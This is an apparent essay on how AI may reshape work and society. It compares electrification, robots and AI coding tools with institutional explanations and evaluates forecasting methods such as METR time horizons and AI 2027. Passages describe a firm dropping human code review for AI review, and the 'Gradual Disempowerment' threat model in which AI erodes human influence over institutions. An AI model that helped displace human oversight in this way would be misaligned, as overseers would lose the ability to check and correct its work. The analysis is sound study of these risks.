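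The delay came largely from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to switch to electricity often used a large motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in a cheap single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners would abandon a sound old one. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which depended partly on state regulation that let utilities serve whole regions.

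Institutions and old buildings affected when electricity changed manufacturing, but most factories eventually changed because those that kept their drive shafts had higher costs. AI will not necessarily take 40 years to have a similar effect, because a software company can reorganise without putting up a new building.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots are a better example of a lasting difference. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007, with different shares of the industries that were adopting robots. A local boom or slump could affect both employment and robot purchases, so they predicted each area's exposure from how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about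 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany from 1994 to 2014 with a similar method in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. Robots reduced factory employment there too, but new jobs in services fully made up for the loss. People who already worked in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks at the same plant. The harm fell mostly on young people, because factories hired fewer of them.

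German labour institutions are a plausible reason for the difference. Unions and works councils, which represent a firm's employees, often accept smaller pay rises in return for secure jobs, and an employer who cannot easily dismiss a welder has a reason to retrain him. However, Germany also makes robots and exports much of what its factories produce, so higher productivity may have brought in foreign orders that saved jobs. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes, but it does count against the idea that robots have the same effect on employment everywhere. Competition also did not remove the difference within twenty years, since Germany kept its unions and remained one of the world's largest exporters.

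### Code that never ships

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately.

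The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of a developer's activity | Level after adoption, compared with 1 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
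| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks further when the software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have had more effect.

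Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines what the AI has produced with work by people, such as reviewing it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. Suppose that code *A* and human effort *H* count equally at some stage. Its output is then

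> *Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code increases output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten increases output by 26%. Adding more code beyond that increases output by almost nothing. To increase it further, the firm needs more human effort or a process that requires less of it.

But a company can change its process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. The AI came to write about 90% of the changes submitted for review. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

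In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. By the later date, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before. The AI's changes took about 20% longer than others to get from a person's first review to acceptance, even after accounting for their larger size.

Chen and Stratton had also found that code review limited the gains from agents. In this firm, that limit lasted only until managers stopped requiring human review. Competitors will probably copy the firm if the unreviewed code works, but the firm will probably bring the reviewers back if it causes expensive failures. An airline has less freedom to experiment, because the law requires a qualified person to approve repairs to its aircraft.

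### Jobs so far

AI has spread less in the wider economy than in software. In a representative US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, only 18% of firms used AI in any business function, though these firms employed 32% of workers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% used it. Most adopters used it in no more than three functions, and only 2% reported reducing employment because of it.

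That small figure does not rule out larger effects later. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in its operation, were more likely to have falling employment. These firms may differ in other ways, so AI did not necessarily cause the decline.

Young workers may already have lost jobs to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs in the same firms. Older workers in the exposed jobs saw no such fall. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap for young workers at 19%, but found no widespread displacement.

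Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, where beginners find it harder to learn from colleagues. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied engineers at a large company and found that those who worked in the same building as their teammates received about a fifth more feedback on their code, and that beginners benefited most. Employers might therefore hire fewer beginners for remote jobs even without AI.

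AI still seems the more likely cause. Remote work became common in 2020, well before the decline began, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out jobs that people can do from home. Higher interest rates hurt many technology firms from 2022, but comparing workers within the same firm removes much of that effect.

A study of Denmark found no comparable effect on workers as a whole. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. About two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Danish workers had the same chatbots as Americans, but the study does not show that Danish institutions protected them, because the records end in 2024 and an average over all workers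 can hide losses among the young. In the German robot study, for example, established workers kept their jobs while young people found it harder to get one.

### Six countries with much the same tools

Countries also differ in how quickly they adopt AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) examined more than 30 million contributions to open-source Python projects on GitHub, using a program trained to recognise AI-written code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new code in such projects in the United States and about 12% in China, with Germany, France, India and Russia in between.

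The American lead was shrinking, as we would expect if other countries were just adopting later. The figure for China is hard to interpret, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products there and many Chinese programmers keep their code on domestic sites. Even similar adoption would not prove similar social effects. American and German car makers both used robots heavily, but workers in the two countries fared differently.

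Governments may also steer the same technology towards different ends. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that it required their leadership, but their political, economic and cultural aims for it differed. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions become hard to abandon once governments have made promises and investments based on them. Their evidence is about governments' plans, which governments do not always carry out.

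### Telling a delay from a lasting difference

A gap between what AI can do and what has happened so far is therefore compatible with every view. Some signs suggest the gap is closing. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains researchers found in particular tasks were missing from aggregate statistics. In March 2026 he changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data, which he took as a sign of gains from AI. One revision is weak evidence, since many other factors affect national productivity.

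Researchers could learn more by following the same gap for years. Suppose they measure some effect of AI in two countries at regular intervals, and that the difference between the countries has a permanent part and a part that shrinks by the same proportion each time. Three measurements, *g*₀, *g*₁ and *g*₂, are then enough to calculate the permanent part:

> (*g*₀*g*₂ − *g*₁²)/(*g*₀ + *g*₂ − 2*g*₁).

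If the measured gap is 20, 14 and then 9.8 percentage points, it will eventually disappear. If it is 20, 14 and then 11, a gap of 8 points will remain. The two series differ only in the third measurement, by 1.2 points, which could easily be survey error. A few years of data on AI will therefore rarely distinguish a delay from a lasting difference.

A difference between countries may also last because one of them bears gradual losses to maintain it. The best test would be a country that has full access to AI, competes openly with others, and keeps different rules. For example, one country might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis while its neighbour lets AI systems work alone. If the first country's patients and investors left for the second until the government dropped the rule, the rule would only have delayed the use of AI without a doctor's approval, as the competition view predicts.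 If the country kept the rule for decades and its health service and economy did about as well as its neighbour's, the institutional view would be right about that rule.

A capability's social effects may also depend on the period. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopt technology faster when power is more evenly spread among them, which suggests that a rule could last in one era but not in another.

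### Reacting to AI before it arrives

People respond to the AI they expect as well as the AI they have. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this could disrupt society before very advanced AI exists. A researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, he describes several mechanisms that could send AI's effects in different directions:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a technology. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks it matters less whether AI really caused a layoff than whether the public blames it.
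- **Mobilisation.** Beliefs can become organised action, as when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.
- **Lock-in.** Early decisions can be hard to reverse. An Act of Parliament in 1846 settled which width of track British railways would use. The decision to publish a model's weights or keep them private may have similarly lasting effects.
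- **Divergence between regimes.** Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections to soften job losses and the Chinese Communist Party to control both deployment and public debate. The United States leaves more to companies.
- **Backlash.** Psychologists have found that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom often try to restore it. Others may become attached to AI companions and defend them.

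The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI progress brings an abrupt break with the past. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation that this point is near. It occurs when people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI. These reactions could prevent the technological singularity, fail to stop it, or provoke a crackdown that strengthens those already in power.

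Some employers have cut jobs in anticipation of AI, which is a small example of expectations having real effects. But Jedlička doesn't say how strong a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, or when one mechanism will outweigh another. He acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model. It is more useful for identifying what a forecast has left out than for predicting what will happen.

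Jedlička expects resistance because earlier workers resisted. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He says that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. That is true of the Luddites, whom the government put down with thousands of soldiers. But Hobsbawm and Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Farm labour was so cheap in winter that many farmers had little to gain from the machines. Resistance therefore worked best against a machine with a small advantage, as the competition view would predict.

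### When competition wears institutions down

The institutional view assumes that institutions will remain strong enough to shape what AI does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken the institutions themselves, without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
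2. AI that does these jobs better or more cheaply reduces that need.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in their roles lose ground to those that do not.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who also have fewer means of influencing them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich from automation can influence laws and public opinion, which allows them to automate more.

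Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have that money because somebody needs their work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people might still live well on investments or government payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

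Kulveit and colleagues share the fear expressed in *Water Above the Ocean* that a government that no longer needs its people's work will have less reason to listen to them. They add that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If so, the unions, courts and elections that the institutional view relies on exist partly because states needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

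Jedlička objects that this account is still technologically deterministic. In his view, it includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse, and it describes people watching their own decline as if they could not strike, riot or elect someone else. He also doubts that countries as different as China and the members of the European Union would all reach the same outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, so the charge that they omit resistance is overstated. They argue that companies that profit from replacing human work would press governments not to protect it, while citizens would have less and less power to push the other way. This explains well why late resistance might fail, but it is less convincing about early resistance, when employers still need people. Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still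 needed writers.

The evidence on software bottlenecks suggests that this leverage could last longer than expected. In the earlier formula, output falls to zero as human effort falls to zero, however much code the AI writes. People who do only a small part of the work can still stop production if nothing can replace that part, as dockworkers can by closing a port. They can keep this power for years while AI does most of the work, until an employer finds a way to do without them entirely.

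But employers can remove such people one task at a time. At the company that told its developers to double their output, nearly a third of code changes eventually had no human reviewer. This required neither a change in the law nor the defeat of a political movement. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of erosion, though a change in how one company makes software is far smaller than a government no longer needing its citizens.

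Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree with Jedlička largely about timing. People who organise while employers and governments still depend on them may be able to protect their role through laws and contracts. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, a revolt that late would have little chance of success.

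Established institutions might also survive after governments stop depending on people's work. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one when oil began to pay for much of its government. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so the state has always depended on them. A stronger test would be a country where AI caused the share of tax revenue from people's wages and spending to fall for decades. If elections still changed its government and public services stayed good, Kulveit and colleagues would have overstated how much institutions depend on the need for human work.

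## What each view implies for forecasting

Each view of AI and society suggests its own way of forecasting, for example, whether elections would still change governments in a country that raised little tax from human work. A forecaster who holds the capability view measures how fast the technology is improving and extends the trend. On the choice view, it makes more sense to study the people in charge, using game theory, role-play or the judgement of those who know them. On the institutional view, the best guide is how earlier technologies spread and what effects they had in comparable places. Researchers have tested several of these methods on past events, so we can compare the methods' track records as well as the reasoning behind them.

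### Extending a cost curve

Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws seem to let people predict years in advance how capable AI models will be. Scaling laws relate a model's size and training to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They are only a few years old, whereas cost data for many other technologies go back decades.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used such data to test six formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They pretended to be in some past year, fitted each formula to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The two most successful single-cause formulas were:

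> Moore's law: cost = *B*e^(−*mt*)
>
> Wright's law: cost = *Bx*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time in years, *x* is the number of units ever produced, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law, the learning curve that solar panels followed, gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were nearly as good.

Under Wright's law, cost depends on production, so a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law cost depends only on time and no one can speed up the decline. But Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If *x* grows at a rate *g*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *gw*, and the two give the same forecast. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly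 better. A cost can therefore fall predictably for decades because buyers keep increasing their orders, and the trend would break if they stopped doing so.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the average change from the last *m* years and extends it *τ* years ahead. The variance of the error is then roughly proportional to

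> *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five years of data, the two terms add up to 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. Error in estimating the trend accounts for a sixth of the variance at one year and two-thirds at ten. Errors in more than 6,000 test forecasts grew in this way. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make the method useless.

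The test was easier than real forecasting, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out, and for decades experts underestimated its cost in the United States by roughly a factor of three. Predicting which technologies will matter is harder still. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined *MIT Technology Review*'s picks for breakthrough technologies and found that the magazine forecast poorly.

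### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates a time if it has no reliable one.
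2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

> *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

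A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours or do everything a professional does in that time. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, whereas professionals rely on knowing their colleagues, customers and the history of a project.

The speed of the trend depends on where one starts measuring. In January, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and recalculated how long the horizon takes to double:

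| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The 89-day figure is the better guide if progress really sped up in 2024, but the 196-day figure is better if a few strong models just happened to come out close together.

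Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a working month, would take log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. That is about 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

The starting point for these forecasts is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. Understanding AI noted in April that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one person's time and another's could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.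 With a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date of the 160-hour horizon by about five months.

Doublings of AI time horizons may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Models could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. That makes part of the rapid growth since 2023 less impressive, but it does not explain the growth during 2025. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, above the easier range.

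### When AI speeds up its own development

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but AI that helps with AI research could shorten it. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out whether this was happening, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

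Outsiders cannot check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

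Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The 160-hour horizon then arrives after 12 months, instead of 13 with a constant doubling time, a difference too small to detect with today's measurements. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, so the assumption must fail at some point. Forecasters who agree about next year can therefore make very different forecasts for 2030.

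### From test tasks to real work

METR updated its measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Coding continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

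Epoch AI found faster progress mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by rewarding correct ones. A trend in these fields may be a poor guide to progress in medicine or management.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of its own researchers' tasks that agents completed alone. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

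We can fit METR's curve to these figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But the calculation shows how one person could conclude from the same data that progress is rapid and another that it has hardly begun. An employer who wants to stop supervising agents needs the higher success rate.

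Naam estimates that the horizon for 80% success on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He finds that the horizons forecast from METR's trend are too long by factors of 33 and 41, respectively. If performance on real work improves as fast as test results, a 33-fold gap is a lag of only five doublings, or 20 months at METR's recent pace. Naam argues that performance on real work has been improving much more slowly, in which case the gap will keep growing.

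### Forecasting what people will do

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green ran experiments comparing ways to predict how people behave in conflicts. He disguised eight real disputes, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a river, and asked people to choose from a list of possible outcomes. In his 2005 results, game theorists chose the real outcome 32% of the time and students using their own judgement 29%, compared with 28% for random guessing. Students who acted out the disputes in assigned roles reached the real outcome 62% of the time.

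Role-players have to respond to offers and insults as they come, and those responses are hard for one person to imagine alone. This may explain their success, but the evidence covers only eight disputes, and Green supplied a list of possible outcomes, which AI forecasters don't have. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 role-playing exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*. Such exercises can reveal moves the project had missed, but the organisers write the rules, including how fast AI improves and how much advantage a lead gives.

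The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita makes stronger claims for game theory. He asks specialists to list everyone who can influence a decision and to estimate what each wants, how much power each has and how much each cares. A computer model then simulates the bargaining. Stanley Feder of the CIA reported that the agency's forecasts with this model were right about 90% of the time. He also found that the analysts' ordinary forecasts were usually right, though vaguer.

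Critics object that outsiders cannot examine many of the forecasts and that the specialists' answers may do most of the work. A simple formula uses the same answers without any game theory:

> forecast = Σ*xᵢcᵢsᵢ* / Σ*cᵢsᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is what actor *i* wants, *cᵢ* is that actor's power and *sᵢ* is how much the actor cares. Suppose a country is deciding how many months outsiders may test a new AI model before its release. Developers want 0, legislators 6 and safety groups 12. Their power is 50, 30 and 20, and they care 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The forecast is 2.8 months, or 3.3 if an accident makes the legislators care as much as the developers. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues tested several bargaining models on 162 disputed points of EU law, and averages of this kind did as well as the more elaborate models or better. Bueno de Mesquita later reported better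 results with a new version of his model.

Unaided experts have a poor record at long-range forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. On average, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. In later tournaments, Tetlock found volunteers who forecast very well by breaking questions into parts and revising their estimates often, but most of those questions concerned the next year or so. He observed that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

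### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

A forecaster can also start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest what usually happens. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries had adopted the technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies.

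The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. In early 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in some part of their business. If AI use follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of technology, the ratio of users to non-users will grow by the same percentage every year. Electric motors took about 21 years to go from supplying 5% of American factories' power to supplying half, so the ratio of electric to other power grew by 15% a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI after about 11 years. The share of American adults with smartphones rose from 35% in 2011 to 77% in 2016, so the ratio of owners to non-owners grew by 39% a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI after about four and a half years.

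Like smartphones, AI needs no new construction, but it does require new ways of working, as electric motors did. No statistical test can determine which similarity matters more, but a forecaster can use several reference classes and treat the spread between the resulting forecasts as part of the uncertainty. The method is also of little use for predicting effects, because a firm that uses AI to draft letters and one that has dismissed its accountants both count as adopters.

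### How AI forecasts have fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on quantities such as test scores had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that August. If everything continued at that pace, an event predicted to happen in 24 months would take 37.

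They graded their qualitative predictions separately and found most of them on schedule. The scenario had described agents that were impressive but unreliable and were starting to change programmers' work. This result deserves less weight because such descriptions are vaguer than test scores and they were grading their own work.

After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo said he expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculated that a doubling of the pace of research put reality several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam, looking at real tasks, found that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long. Because *AI 2027* linked test scores, research speed and practical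 work, reality can be ahead of the scenario on one and behind it on another.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, began 2026 with a median forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She had started from a model with a five-hour horizon, and a new model reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after that one's release. Even a seven-month doubling time would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 32 in the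 remaining ten months.

These errors all concern capabilities. Forecasts of social outcomes also need an assumption about what people will do, which forecasters often leave implicit. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so no company or government decides to slow it down. Jedlička criticises a similar assumption in a model of self-improving AI that allows for "no external disruptions" except limited resources. The assumption is legitimate for finding out what is technically possible, but anyone who reads the resulting date as the most likely one is also assuming that nobody will choose to slow progress down.

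In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's forecast explicitly depends on whether people slow AI development. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than half, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised not to see something close to such an AI by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and adds that collective action by companies or governments would make these timelines longer.

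### Combining the methods

A forecaster can give each method its own part of the work:

> P(outcome) = Σ*ᵣ* P(*r*) × P(outcome | *r*)

Here *r* is one possible response by companies and governments, and the sum is over all possible responses. Methods for predicting what these actors will do give P(*r*), the probability of each response. Trends and reference classes help estimate P(outcome | *r*), the probability of the outcome if that response occurs.

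Suppose the outcome is that most companies in a country let AI close their monthly accounts without a person's approval. The government either requires such approval or does not. The numbers below are invented, and the last two inputs assume the AI is good enough to close the accounts.

| Input | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *C*: AI is good enough | 40% | 95% |
| *R*: the law requires approval | 10% | 40% |
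| *A*: most companies drop approval if there is no law | 5% | 80% |
| *B*: most companies drop approval even with a law | 1% | 10% |

The chance of the outcome is *C* × [(1 − *R*) × *A* + *R* × *B*], which is 1.8% in one year and 49% in ten.

If one input is wrong by 30 percentage points, the effect on the answer depends on which input it is. In the one-year forecast, raising *A* to 35% increases the answer to 13%, while raising *C* to 70% increases it only to 3.2% and raising *R* to 40% reduces it to 1.4%, so the speed at which companies change their habits matters most. In the ten-year forecast, raising *R* to 70% reduces the answer to 29%, while lowering *A* to 50% gives 32% and lowering *C* to 65% gives 34%. Here the government's decision matters most, though not by much. Unfortunately, Tetlock's experts would have been least able to predict a political decision ten years away.

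The rival views differ over *B* as well as *R*. Someone who expects competition to lead to any such law being repealed or ignored within ten years might set *B* at 80%, the same as *A*. The forecast is then 76% whatever the government decides. Someone who expects the law to last, as supporters of the institutional view might, would keep *B* low. Studying historical cases of laws under competitive pressure would therefore improve this forecast more than another month of test scores.

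In the formula, *C* and *R* can also affect each other. A government is more likely to act if AI improves quickly or causes an accident, so *R* can depend on *C*. The responses should include those that slow AI, because a pause by all the leading developers could lower *C*. A pause by only one developer would barely affect it over ten years.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People read forecasts and act on them. Jedlička draws on a sociological idea called performativity, the claim that descriptions can help create what they describe. The standard example is a formula for pricing stock options, published in 1973. Traders began using it to decide what to pay, and for some years market prices moved closer to the prices it gave. Chipmakers similarly planned by Moore's law.

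A forecast can start a race. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States sped up its missile programmes. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had only about four such missiles ready to fire, and it spent the rest of the decade catching up with the United States. Similarly, if each AI developer reads a forecast that its rivals will not slow down, it has less reason to slow down itself.

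In the Assurance Game between developers, a ten-point difference in a published forecast can decide the outcome. With the payoffs used earlier, each developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If both believe a forecast that puts this chance at 60%, both proceed. If the forecast is 70%, both pause. Neither forecast accurately describes what the developers then do.

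A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40% if nobody warns of it, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt precautions that remove five points of risk. If *f* is the forecast, the actual risk is 0.4 − 0.5*f*. A forecaster who publishes 40% reduces the risk to 20% and looks alarmist afterwards. Publishing 27% would be accurate, since 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.27 is also about 0.27, but would leave people in more danger. Herbert Simon and others showed in 1954 that some forecast will stay accurate once published whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the number.

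In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, warned of "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones. Zvi reports that he also called for a pause. If developers paused and no disaster followed, his critics and supporters could still disagree about whether he had been wrong or the pause had prevented it.

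A conditional forecast reduces this problem. Christiano could give one probability of a disaster if no leading developer pauses by a certain date and another if they all do. If his readers then brought about a pause, that would not refute his first number, and they could see from the two numbers how much he thought a pause would help. But only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored.

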